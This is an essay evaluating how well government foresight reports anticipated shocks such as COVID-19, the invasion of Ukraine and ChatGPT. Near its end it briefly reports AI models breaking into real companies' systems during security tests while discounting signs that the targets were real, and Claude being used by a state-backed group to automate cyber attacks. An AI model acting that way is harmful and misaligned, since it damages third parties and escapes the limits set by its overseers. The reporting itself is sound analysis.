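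Some foresight work continues outside government. Mathew Burrows, who led the writing of the 2008 and 2012 editions of *Global Trends*, now works at the Stimson Center. In a talk there he defended the series, crediting it with accurate predictions from the rise of populism to COVID-19. The COVID-19 claim holds up well, at least for the 2012 edition, but the National Intelligence Council's clearest statement on populism came in 2017, after the Brexit vote and Trump's election. Another Washington think tank, the Atlantic Council, publishes a yearly foresight series. Its fifth edition, *Global Foresight 2036*, draws on a survey of nearly 450 experts, who expect a diminished Russia and a frozen war in Ukraine. Incoming administrations don't have to read either think tank's work, just as presidents didn't have to read *Global Trends*.

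### Europe and Singapore since 2022

In August 2025, the same month as Gabbard's cuts, the German government set up a national security council whose staff are supposed to do strategic foresight as well as manage crises. GPPi's researchers had urged Germany to build such a unit, modelled on those in Finland, Canada, Singapore and the United States.

The EU has kept publishing foresight reports, including a new ESPAS outlook to 2040, issued in 2024, and a series from the Commission, whose 2025 report was on resilience. In March 2025 the Commission proposed a preparedness strategy that includes asking households to keep enough supplies for 72 hours. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence published the seventh edition of *Global Strategic Trends*, which looks to 2055, in 2024. In 2025 the government added an analysis of chronic risks, the slow-moving problems that a register of emergencies tends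 to miss. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures still works from the Prime Minister's Office, and most of its scanning stays inside the government.

None of these four bodies is known to have published a count of what its earlier reports got right and wrong. Only the National Intelligence Council had paid outsiders to review its whole series and printed a summary of their findings, in 2012. The council wrote in 2021 that its staff had again examined the earlier editions for lessons, but the only assessment it published was the short essay on COVID-19.

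## What separated the hits from the misses

The official reports and warnings produced three hits, 13 partial hits and 11 misses across the seven shocks. "Council" in the table means the National Intelligence Council.

| Shock | Hit | Partial hit | Miss | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001 | None | Council 2000 | Council 1997 | Not known |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | None | Council 2000 | Council 1997 and 2004 | Not known |
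| Arab uprisings, 2010–11 | None | Council 2000; Council 2004 (weak) | Council 2008 | Not known |
| Migration to Europe, 2015 | None | ESPAS 2015 (weak) | EU Institute for Security Studies 2012; Council 2012 | Not known |
| Brexit vote, 2016 | None | None | Council 2012; ESPAS 2015 | No warning to act on |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Council 2012; Global Preparedness Monitoring Board 2019 | Council 2004, 2008 (strong) and 2017 (weak); ESPAS 2015 (weak); British Foresight study 2006; British risk register | None | Some for the register, including a draft emergency law; too late for the Board; otherwise not known |
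| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | American and British early warnings 2021–22 | Council 2012 (weak) and 2017 | ESPAS 2015 and 2019; Council 2021 | Early warnings led to missile deliveries and draft sanctions; otherwise not known |

Only one of the three hits, the council's 2012 passage on pandemics, came from a long-range outlook. The other two came from the Monitoring Board, which wrote only about health emergencies, and from intelligence officers who were watching Russian troops gather. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the council's staff knew their own earlier editions and its four passages on pandemics are closer to one judgement than to four. That leaves only seven cases for an explanation to fit.

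### Recurring hazards and one-off decisions

COVID-19 is the only shock that none of the reports missed. On the other six, long-range reports received 18 scores, 11 of them misses. Pandemics recur, specialists study past ones, and they can start without anyone deciding to start them. Both outlooks missed Brexit, which depended on one prime minister's promise and a narrow vote, and no member state had ever left the EU before.

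Repetition also lets forecasters learn from their mistakes. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a study of forecasts made during the outbreak, cites weather forecasters as an example of good calibration, meaning that events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. People who write about severe pandemics may wait a century, so knowledge of earlier cases helped them instead.

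But financial crises recur too, and the council's 2004 edition missed the one in 2008. Refugee movements into Europe also recur. In 1992, during the wars in Yugoslavia, about 438,000 people applied for asylum in Germany, yet the EU's 2012 outlook expected migration to Europe to weaken. The difference seems to be which earlier case the writers had in mind. In 2008 and 2012 the council was thinking of SARS, which resembled the next pandemic. In 2004 it was thinking of Mexico and Thailand, and the next crash began in the United States. British planners could have drawn on both influenza and SARS but put nearly all their effort into influenza.

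Political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 support part of the distinction. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined predictions for the following five, ten and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Experts can follow a nuclear programme over the years it takes to build, but a border can move because one leader decides to invade. Russia's attack on Ukraine was such a decision, and the people who foresaw it had evidence of the leader's plans as well as general knowledge of Russia.

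### Direction and speed

The council's academic reviewers had praised how well it predicted the direction of change but faulted its predictions of pace, and the scores support their view. Its editions correctly predicted that China would rise, and ESPAS correctly predicted that more refugees would come, but both changes were much bigger or faster than the writers expected. Getting the direction right is enough for a partial hit, but it is little help with a shock, which is by definition a sudden change.

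Intelligence analysts have long noticed that estimates tend to miss breaks with the past. In 1958 American officials reviewed more than 80 of their own estimates on the Soviet Union and found that they had failed to foresee the change in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955 and the 1956 upheavals in Eastern Europe. The reviewer thought that the worst errors all came from reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc would change. A panel that the CIA's director set up in 1983 reached a similar verdict on estimates made before historic surprises, and called the fault a "prejudice toward continuity". *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an article in the CIA's journal that draws on the panel's work, argues that analysts are very good at extending trends, but that even experienced analysts are guessing when they face a break in a trend or are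 asked when one will come.

James Wirtz, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, and Roger George, a CIA analyst for 30 years, checked the forecasts in the council's 2008 edition in *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022). They argue that scholars and practitioners have spent too little time studying why such forecasts are accurate, mistaken, or miss important developments altogether. They conclude that several analytical biases shaped the edition. It tended to extend present conditions into the future. After several years of fast growth and record oil prices, the council projected unprecedented growth and a strain on energy supplies, although a deep recession had already begun and American shale production was about to rise.

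The EU Institute for Security Studies, which had written the EU's 2012 outlook, examined its own mistakes and other people's in EUISS's *What we got wrong*. It lists six reasons why predictions fail:

- assuming that tomorrow will resemble today
- drawing a recent trend as a straight line
- assuming that a new thing must drive out an old one
- fear or hope
- missing knowledge
- a change of policy that prevents the predicted event

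The institute gives its own 2012 claim that human rights ideals were making the use of force less legitimate as an example of excessive hope. It attributes the council's error about Russia in 2000 partly to Washington's loss of Russia specialists after the Cold War and partly to too much attention to the Russian economy. Writing before COVID-19, it gave pandemics as its example of excessive fear, because swine flu had turned out milder than many people expected. A forecaster who corrects for the last error can easily make the opposite one, as the council did in 2012 when it expected China's economy to overtake America's before 2030.

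### Single events and chains of events

Most of the shocks came at the end of a series of events. Suppose an analyst in early 2011 had considered whether protests in Syria would become a civil war, the war would drive millions of people abroad, the neighbouring countries would run short of money to look after them, and many refugees would then leave for Europe. Even if each step had a 60 percent chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four was 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. By March 2015 the first three had already happened and ESPAS had only the last one left to judge, which is a large part of why it did better than the two reports of 2012.

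Analysts also tend to work on one country at a time. Christoph Meyer, who studies warnings of war at King's College London, writes in *Why intelligence-based foresight has lacked impact* that this made them miss what happened between countries, such as Islamic State's use of the weak border between Syria and Iraq, or Moscow's reaction to the 2013–14 protests in Kyiv.

Yet September 11 was a single event, and the council had only a partial hit and a miss on it. So the difference between single events and chains does not separate the shocks the reports caught from those they missed. It does show where a good warning starts to go wrong. The council described the virus well but did not foresee lockdowns, and American intelligence officers described the invasion well but expected Kyiv to fall in days. In both cases the writers knew a great deal about the danger but had thought much less about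 how people would respond to it.

### What officials may put in writing

British officials discussed a Leave vote in private but could not publish anything about it, and the European Commission refused to admit to a plan B. This explains the silence in London and Brussels but not the council's miss, because American analysts were free to write about Britain. The council had also published material that was unwelcome to allies and its own government, including on upheaval in Saudi Arabia and a sustained American downturn. The ban covered only subjects on which the writers' own government was fighting a political battle at the time.

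Secrecy may matter more. GPPi describes public outlooks such as *Global Trends* as communication tools and says that governments keep their best work on the future secret, for instance on quantum technology. Meyer's examples support this. In 2009 the EU's intelligence centre imagined something like the Arab uprisings, a scenario missing from the public edition of *Global Trends* the year before. If that is typical, the published record makes officials look less perceptive than they were. But outsiders cannot count how many of the centre's other scenarios never happened, and one success remembered afterwards is weak evidence.

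### Warnings with an owner and a budget

The last explanation is that warnings tended to be used when an institution had both the responsibility and the means to act on them. The Bank of England prepared for a Leave vote because it had a legal duty to protect the financial system and cash to lend. Britain could send missiles to Ukraine in January 2022 because it had them in stock and a ministry was in charge of them. No one was responsible for acting on the lessons of Exercise Alice, and officials had still not done the planned work on quarantine by 2020.

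The warnings in these cases were also precise and urgent, which weakens the explanation because people may have acted for that reason. The Bank knew the exact day of the vote, and the intelligence officers gave an approximate date for the attack. Exercise Cygnus, held in October 2016, is a cleaner comparison because the same officials drew several lessons from it. They finished the emergency law but not the plans for extra hospital capacity or the new pandemic strategy. A few lawyers can draft a bill at little cost, whereas extra hospital capacity needs money every year. Having an owner does not guarantee action either. The European Commission had the power to trigger the early-warning clause for Greece's asylum system, but the question of who would pay gave it a good reason not to.

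### What larger samples add

Studies of hundreds or thousands of forecasts would be better evidence than seven shocks, but governments have seldom allowed them. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, write that American intelligence agencies have never systematically measured how often their estimates are right. Since 2007 an office under the director of national intelligence has instead reviewed whether reports are objective, well sourced and logically argued, but a report can meet these standards and still be wrong. Special inquiries look into notorious failures, and many managers judge analysts by how much they publish.

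The one serious earlier attempt to check how estimates had held up came from the CIA's Office of National Estimates. Under Sherman Kent, it completed about 150 reviews between 1955 and 1962, covering more than 200 estimates. Most concluded that the main judgements had held up. Kent wrote that his staff had been much less successful at judging estimates of less tangible things than estimates of things they could count, such as economic growth. But the reviewers gave no percentages, seem to have had no fixed standard, and were judging their own agencies' work. Kent was relieved when the programme lapsed. His deputy later reckoned that a full count would mean checking some 25,000 judgements, many hedged or conditional.

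Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the usual objections are weaker than they look. A single wrong estimate may be bad luck, but luck evens out over hundreds of estimates, and managers can record how important each one is before anyone knows the outcome. The two also think the agencies would gain from keeping a record. Without one, Congress judges them by their most painful surprise, as it did in hearings on the Arab uprisings in 2011. Journalists do the same, as when The Washington Times (2012) listed American estimates that were wrong about Cuba in 1962, Israel's nuclear plans in 1964 and Iraq's weapons in 2002 without reporting how many others had been right.

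Canada did keep a record. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, went through the reports that a small assessment unit in the prime minister's department had written between March 2005 and December 2011. They recorded every forecast and the probability the analysts had given it, from 0 to 10 out of 10, then asked specialists what had happened. The 1,514 forecasts covered periods of up to about a year. A typical one gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would launch an offensive war within six months.

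The analysts were on the right side of even odds 94 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.074, where zero is perfect. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. Experienced analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen. The analysts as a group were too cautious, especially on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that moving each forecast of 75 percent up to 90 and each of 25 percent down to 10, with similar shifts elsewhere on the scale, would have cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to under five.

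The result is impressive, but it covers forecasts over months, when most things stay as they are, and the council wrote about decades. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the wording was too vague to judge, and about 16 percent of all the forecasts had no number, only words such as "could" or "might". Including either group with middling probabilities or outcomes hardly changed the average, which rose to 0.090 or 0.097. But Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) found that forecasts lose much of their accuracy when readers have to guess what a word such as "likely" means, and it recommends printing numbers.

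*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) seems to contradict the Canadian study. In it, Jeffrey Friedman, who co-wrote the 2014 article, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true about 60 percent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

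Friedman also asked half of one group to estimate the chance that Islamic State had killed more civilians than the Nigerian group Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half the chance of the reverse. Since only one can be true, the two average answers should add up to no more than 100 percent. Friedman found from such pairs that officials tended to accept false statements as true. Two minutes of training, in which they saw data on how overconfident people usually are, improved their answers significantly.

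The two findings can both be right. Friedman's officials were answering survey questions on many subjects, whereas the Canadian analysts were writing about their own subjects in reports for ministers, and had time to check. The difference matters for training. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argue that agencies that warn analysts only against overconfidence will push them into vagueness and make their reports less useful. The people who read the reports may need that warning more than the analysts do.

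Training can help the writers too. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports on a forecasting tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. Some people were consistently better than others. They tended to score higher on reasoning tests, know more about politics and be more open-minded. Training in probability and working in a team that shared information also helped.

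### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

Evidence on longer periods is much poorer. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the American grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy searched for good studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned one that aimed to check 400 forecasts, but concluded that it could learn little from any of these studies. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 can be checked, and was about 4 percent too high. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and few had much reason to be accurate, since nobody planned to check. Researchers also rarely had a baseline, such as a simple trend line, for judging whether a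 forecast had been difficult.

The foundation also points out that experts' accuracy in Tetlock's earlier results fell towards chance, but by less than people who quote the finding usually suppose. The popular version is that accuracy falls to chance within five years.

Japan has the longest official record. Roughly every five years since 1971, its government has asked large panels of specialists when particular technologies will arrive, and has later checked their forecasts. About two decades after the first survey, officials counted roughly two thirds of the topics as achieved at least in part, but fewer than a third in full. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how partly achieved topics are judged. The survey was also meant to guide research spending, so some forecasts may have come true partly because they influenced that spending.

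Conservation scientists have done something closer to a test of horizon scanning. In 2009 William Sutherland and colleagues chose 15 little-known issues that might come to matter for wildlife, and ten years later they and other specialists assessed what had become of them. Five issues, including microplastic pollution and laboratory-grown meat, had the greatest effect, six had a moderate effect, one had a small effect, and three had not emerged. Eleven out of 15 with at least a moderate effect is a good result for issues chosen because few people were discussing them. However, some of the scanners were assessing their own choices, and the result would be more informative if compared with a similar score for the issues they had considered and rejected.

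The World Economic Forum has asked business leaders, officials and academics to rank global risks since 2006. Its *Global Risks Report 2025* looks back at 20 editions. The bursting of an asset bubble was among the top long-term risks during and just after the financial crisis, then fell sharply. War between states rose from 24th to 7th in 2010–11, around the time the Syrian war began. Respondents were supposed to be thinking ten years ahead, but they often seem to have been reacting to current news. The review compares the rankings with one another and does not score them against events.

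Some private forecasters do publish reviews of their own forecasts. The consultancy Stratfor publishes a yearly scorecard, most recently *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026), and GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025 reviewed* goes through a risk list item by item. GZERO judged its warning about Iran's weakness "dead on the money" after the 12-day war of 2025. Both firms are grading their own work and have a commercial interest in looking accurate, but readers can at least dispute the grades.

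### Good warnings and leaders who ignored them

Meyer believes that the quality of analysis matters, but that leaders' willingness to listen matters more. Besides the EU paper of 2009, he cites an American estimate from 1990 that predicted the break-up of Yugoslavia and a German assessment from 2020 that described a new Taliban emirate as the most likely long-term outcome in Afghanistan. He argues that useful foresight upsets existing policies. It may expose a weakness in defence or energy supply that a government cannot afford to repair, so officials find ways to stop such work from appearing or being noticed. GPPi adds that everybody favours prevention in theory, but nobody is rewarded for it.

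A minister can believe a warning and still have good personal reasons not to act on it. In principle, preparing is worth the money when it costs less than the probability of the event multiplied by the loss that preparation would avoid. A 25 percent chance of an avoidable £10 billion loss would justify spending up to £2.5 billion. But a minister who acts on four such warnings will, on average, see three come to nothing, and opponents will call the spending waste. The money also comes out of one department's budget this year, while the savings may go to another department under another government.

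This account fits Britain's handling of its pandemic exercises, Europe's neglect of the refugee agencies' appeals, and Berlin's doubts about the invasion, but it fits the long-range outlooks badly. In 11 cases the reports contained no warning for a leader to ignore, and several of the partial hits were only a sentence or two that gave no scale or place. Meyer's examples also come from looking back for warnings that proved right. Other warnings, such as the EU border agency's alarm about Libya in 2015, would have misled anyone who followed them. Friedman's results also seem to conflict with Meyer's account, because officials who tend to accept whatever statement they see do not seem likely to reject warnings by habit. They may also accept a reassuring statement, which is roughly what happened in Paris and Berlin.

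### Reports that name everything

Good evidence supports the opposite complaint, that the reports contain so many possibilities that some are bound to come true. The council's 2000 edition has the best record on the early shocks partly because it listed so much, and pandemics happen often enough that merely mentioning one was reasonably likely to prove right. Bobby W., who is sympathetic to scenarios, warns that a long list without probabilities or signs to watch for only adds to a policymaker's confusion.

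Reports that named every possible shock would have no misses, but the outlooks where a warning would have counted most left out a British exit from the EU, a mass movement of refugees into Europe and a banking collapse that started in America. The council's 2008 page on pandemics also gave details that could have been wrong, such as the region, the type of virus and the spread by people without symptoms. The complaint that these reports named everything is fair for their lists of risks, but not for their best pages.

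To judge what the rest is worth, somebody would have to compare the reports with a baseline from the same year, such as a trend line or the guesses of well-informed newspaper readers. Nobody is known to have done this for *Global Trends*. In the one rough comparison available, extending the trend in EU asylum applications at the start of 2015 would have given a figure that was too low, but far more useful than the "new waves" that ESPAS predicted without a number.

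### Whether accuracy is the right measure

In Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), Jon Western, a professor of international relations, replied to Michael Horowitz and Tetlock's criticism of the series. He doubted that slightly better probabilities would make the United States safer, because the world was becoming more complicated faster than forecasters could improve. He also pointed out that a government that believes a forecast may change its policy and so make the forecast false, and that more accurate forecasts might even do harm by giving leaders false confidence about the future. Western suspected the exercises reveal more about the present than about the future, and he thought they were worth keeping because they force analysts to spell out their assumptions.

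Bobby W., a CIA analyst, reaches a similar view. Borrowing a comparison from a former CIA official, the analyst writes that policymakers want to know the final score, but analysts are better at scouting reports on the teams. *What Do We Really Know* (2025) recalls an even stronger case for modesty, which went to President George W. Bush in 2001, within months of the September 11 attacks. In it, Linton Wells, a Pentagon official, imagined a British policymaker in 1900, when Britain was the world's leading power, who would have worried about France. Wells then moved forward through the century to show how often that person's expectations would have been overturned.

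Some forecasts do defeat themselves by prompting action, and the EU institute gives good examples. Engineers fixed the date fault that could have crashed computers on 1 January 2000, and governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It would be a mistake to score those warnings as wrong. But this defence needs evidence that somebody acted, and there is none for nearly every outlook in the table. Friedman found that officials already have too much false confidence, and that seeing how often people are wrong reduces it. Publishing a record of errors would probably do the same.

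Planners who imagine possible futures and focus on their effects, instead of estimating probabilities, avoid some errors of judgement but remain open to many others, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. People also prepare for the particular events they have imagined, and the council's pandemic scenarios included border closures but no school closures.

Exercise Cygnus is still the best evidence that an exercise can prepare officials for a shock it doesn't predict. It rehearsed the wrong virus, but it led to an emergency law that was ready when Parliament needed one in 2020. However, the officials who took part kept a strategy that assumed a pandemic could not be stopped. A more accurate picture of the next virus would have given them a reason to change it.

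## What official reports said about AI and what happened

Artificial intelligence (AI) developed gradually, but this section judges earlier reports against the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, was a free chatbot that could answer questions, write essays and draft computer code. It ran on a language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. Analysts estimated that 100 million people were using it within two months. An earlier report therefore counts as anticipating this shock if it foresaw AI that could do office and professional work and that the general public would use. Predictions of spam filters or face recognition do not count, because both were already common in the 2010s.

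### Robots and big data, 2012 to 2017

The 2012 edition of the National Intelligence Council's Global Trends report had a separate section on new technologies, written after the council talked to government laboratories and to entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley. Its main subjects in computing were social networks, "smart cities" and big data, meaning data sets too large for ordinary software. It mentioned AI mainly as something that might one day help people find the right information without being overwhelmed by the rest, but the council thought it highly uncertain how fast this would happen, or whether it would happen at all. It listed translation and language processing only among the things that internet companies already did with their data. The closest it came to describing a chatbot was a remark that better data tools could "enable more intuitive and humanlike interaction with computers".

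The council wrote more about robots. It expected them to replace human labour entirely in some factories by 2030, but thought that any change in patterns of work "may be relatively slow". It reasonably pointed out that engineers had not yet found a way to make robots understand their surroundings or cope with the unexpected. In the autumn of 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Researchers now usually date the AI boom from that contest, but the council was finishing its report at the time and could not fairly be expected to have noticed.

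The best early passages on AI are in the Government Office for Science's *Artificial intelligence* (2016), a report that grew out of a seminar for British officials and outside experts. The office wrote that software "bots" could learn routine administrative jobs, deal with colleagues and plan schedules. Newsrooms were already using machine learning to draft articles, and similar technology could produce financial reports and executive briefings. In government, AI could help write advice for ministers. The office also warned that a degree "will not necessarily insulate an employee" from automation, because some graduate jobs consist largely of routine mental work.

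The report described a problem that officials now face every day. Governments would keep a person in charge of important decisions, but that person provides no oversight if they never question the AI's advice, and will look reckless if they overrule it and the decision turns out badly.

The office did not expect AI to write software. It listed programming among the jobs that would grow alongside AI, and cited a projection that Britain would have about 20 percent more programmers and software developers in 2022 than in 2012. The projection period ended a month after ChatGPT came out. The office did not say when drafting software would spread, and reported that estimates of the share of British jobs at risk ranged from 10 to 35 percent.

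In January 2017 the National Intelligence Council moved AI into its headline findings, writing that automation and AI "threaten to change industries faster than economies can adjust". In the "Islands" scenario, the fictional economist who mentions a pandemic in 2023 also says that AI had "disrupted more industries than economists expected", and that displaced workers had pushed some governments out of trade agreements. In another scenario, AI systems advising generals mistake deterrent signals for signs of aggression. This worsens a 2028 crisis between India and Pakistan, which ends in the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

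Near the end of the report, the council withdrew much of its warning. It cited a study which found that technology could replace 45 percent of the activities people are paid to do, including some done by doctors, financial managers and senior executives, but wrote that "fears of widespread displacement have proven unfounded" since the nineteenth century. It expected the most dramatic early job losses among drivers of trucks, taxis and buses. By 2026 driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but people still drove most taxis and nearly all trucks.

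Specialists did much better in the same year. In May 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues published *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. The median estimates were that AI would translate languages better than people by 2024, write high-school essays better by 2026 and drive trucks better by 2027. Language models could write a passable school essay by the end of 2022. So by 2017 specialists could name the kind of work AI would take on and give a rough date for it.

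### The editions of 2019 and 2021

ESPAS wrote in April 2019 that machine intelligence "is beginning to rival human intelligence". It expected machines to replace people in repetitive and mechanical work, with drivers, mail sorters and telephone operators hit hardest, and thought the change would probably be "incremental". It did not mention language models, although two months earlier OpenAI had announced one called GPT-2 and held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news.

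ESPAS also published dates, which makes its report easier to check. It reproduced a chart from a 2015 World Economic Forum survey in which more than 800 executives and experts estimated when various technologies would reach a tipping point. Three of the AI dates have passed or are about to.

| Tipping point | Average date | What the survey meant by it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and white-collar jobs | 2025 | AI performs 30 percent of company audits | Unclear; auditors use AI widely, but people still sign the accounts |
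| AI and decision-making | 2026 | The first AI on a company's board | A Hong Kong investment firm had already announced one in 2014, largely for publicity |
| Driverless cars | 2026 | One in ten cars on American roads | Miss; the share is far lower |

The chart's forecast that AI would reach office work around the middle of the decade was correct, but its forecast for cars was far too optimistic. ESPAS also correctly warned that China and the United States were leaving Europe behind in AI. In December 2026 the strongest public models came from three American companies, and the best models that anyone could download and run were Chinese.

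The National Intelligence Council had the best opportunity to anticipate the advances in language models, because it published its next edition in March 2021. OpenAI had described a much larger model, GPT-3, ten months earlier, and the *Guardian* had printed an essay GPT-3 wrote in September 2020. The council wrote that AI was becoming mainstream, would transform almost all industries, and would create some kinds of job and eliminate others. It discussed deepfakes, surveillance, biased decisions and weapons. It expected AI to benefit "almost every aspect of life" by 2040, giving as examples health care, transport, education, farming and "improved software for everyday tasks". Its section on AI does not mention language models or programs that write code.

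The council did discuss artificial general intelligence, a system that would match or exceed a person's ability to understand and learn. It noted on a timeline from 1970 to 2060 that the "emergence and capability" of such a system "are unclear". In a box on threats to human existence, it listed "runaway AI" beside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. It also quoted an estimate that AI could add 1.2 percent a year to world output if 70 percent of companies adopted some form of it by 2030.

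None of the five reports named language models, AI that writes software, or chatbots for the public. On research, the council wrote in 2017 that computers could make it cheaper to design drugs, and in 2021 that AI would help speed up work on new materials. In both cases AI was a tool for human scientists, and neither passage gave a date.

| Report | Nearest it came | By when | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
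| National Intelligence Council, 2012 | More humanlike interaction with computers | No date | Miss |
| Government Office for Science, 2016 | Software that drafts reports and advice | Already starting | Partial hit |
| National Intelligence Council, 2017 | AI changing industries, including well-paid professions | About 2028, in a scenario | Partial hit, weak |
| ESPAS, 2019 | Machines rivalling human intelligence | White-collar work by 2025, in a chart | Partial hit, weak |
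| National Intelligence Council, 2021 | AI in almost every part of life | 2040 | Partial hit, weak |

A stricter marker could count the last three as misses. "AI will change work" is nearly as broad as "terrorism", and an official who believed it would probably have prepared for the wrong change by retraining lorry drivers.

### Official work after ChatGPT

Britain acted first among the governments in this comparison. Between April and September 2023, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts on frontier AI, its term for the most capable general-purpose models. The government published the results that October, a week before its international summit on AI safety. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023) describes three papers covering present capabilities, security risks up to 2025 and possible futures up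 to 2030.

Only the second paper covers a period that has ended. It mainly concluded that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, would do more to speed up and enlarge existing threats than to create new ones. It expected the greatest harm by 2025 in areas such as fraud, fake images and cyber attacks. Officials thought AI was not yet good at finding unknown flaws in software and was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025.

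That claim was clear and specified a date, and it was narrowly right. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with Claude doing 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepping in for only a few decisions. The paper's remark about software flaws was soon out of date. By mid-November 2026 researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck credited most of the rise to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The paper still counts as a hit for its own period, because it named the right threats, ranked them correctly and said what would not yet happen.

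The third paper attracted the most attention for a sentence on human extinction, which the Journal quotes in *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023). Many experts thought the risk very unlikely, because an AI would have to outpace attempts to control it, take over critical systems and avoid being switched off. But officials concluded that there was too little evidence to rule it out. Nothing that happens before 2030, other than the catastrophe itself, could show that conclusion to be wrong.

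Some evidence has emerged on the conditions the experts named. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they discounted signs that the targets were real. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. These were failures of control, but far from the takeover the experts had in mind.

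The paper's scenarios for 2030 range from "AI disappoints" to "Advanced AI on a knife edge", in which a company launches a system that seems to have general intelligence. In the fuller version, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, officials said they had left out largely benign scenarios because most experts thought governments would have to intervene. They also warned that they had worked fast and that parts "may also soon become dated". The office says it wrote the scenarios in 2023 and published them in 2025.

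The Government Office for Science replaced its first set of AI scenarios in 2026, three years into the seven they were meant to cover. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) says that departments had used the first set widely and were still asking for it. The new set also has five scenarios, called Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They run from slow progress with less disruption than expected to a rapid take-off with large economic effects, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Replacing the first set so early was sensible. But both sets range from disappointment to upheaval, so each will contain something close to what happens, and neither can be judged right or wrong unless its scenarios are given probabilities.

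In November 2024 an expert group on AI futures at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published ten priority benefits and ten priority risks of AI. In 2026 the OECD set out four paths for AI to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treated all four as plausible.

The International AI Safety Report gives a fuller account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads it with a panel nominated by about 30 governments. In the first full edition, in January 2025, Bengio and 95 other experts wrote that progress in the coming months and years could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, a range that excluded only decline. After they finished writing in early December, but before publication, OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3, so they had to add a note at the front. o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some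 of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Later that year the team began issuing short updates between editions.

The second edition, in February 2026, came closer to a forecast. It reported that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, could reliably do programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. It projected that agents would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the trend continued. At the rate it used, a doubling about every seven months, agents would reliably do tasks of roughly an hour and a half by December 2026. By that month, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than "reliably", so the gap is smaller than it looks, but the projection was probably too slow.

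The clearest dated statement from Brussels came in May 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that the EU had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050 when it negotiated its current budget, but that she now expected this in 2026. Scientists asked her to withdraw the claim, which rested largely on statements by the heads of AI companies. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to score exactly, but 2026 was a much better date than 2050. Her account of the earlier view is odd, because ESPAS had told the same institutions in 2019, during the budget talks, that machines were beginning to rival human intelligence, a statement that officials either did not believe or did not read.

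In June 2025 the Commission's research centre published the *Generative AI Outlook Report*, which focuses more on effects in areas such as health, education and science than on how fast the models will improve.

### Forecasters who gave numbers

Anyone can measure the errors of forecasters who state probabilities, and such forecasters have been wrong about AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems. The forecasters expected the best system to answer about 13 percent correctly by the middle of 2022 and 52 percent by 2025. The best system reached 50 percent in June 2022.

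The largest test began that same month. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast dangers to humanity and many smaller developments. Some were specialists in the subject, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, mostly in politics and economics. They made their forecasts between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), so they finished weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

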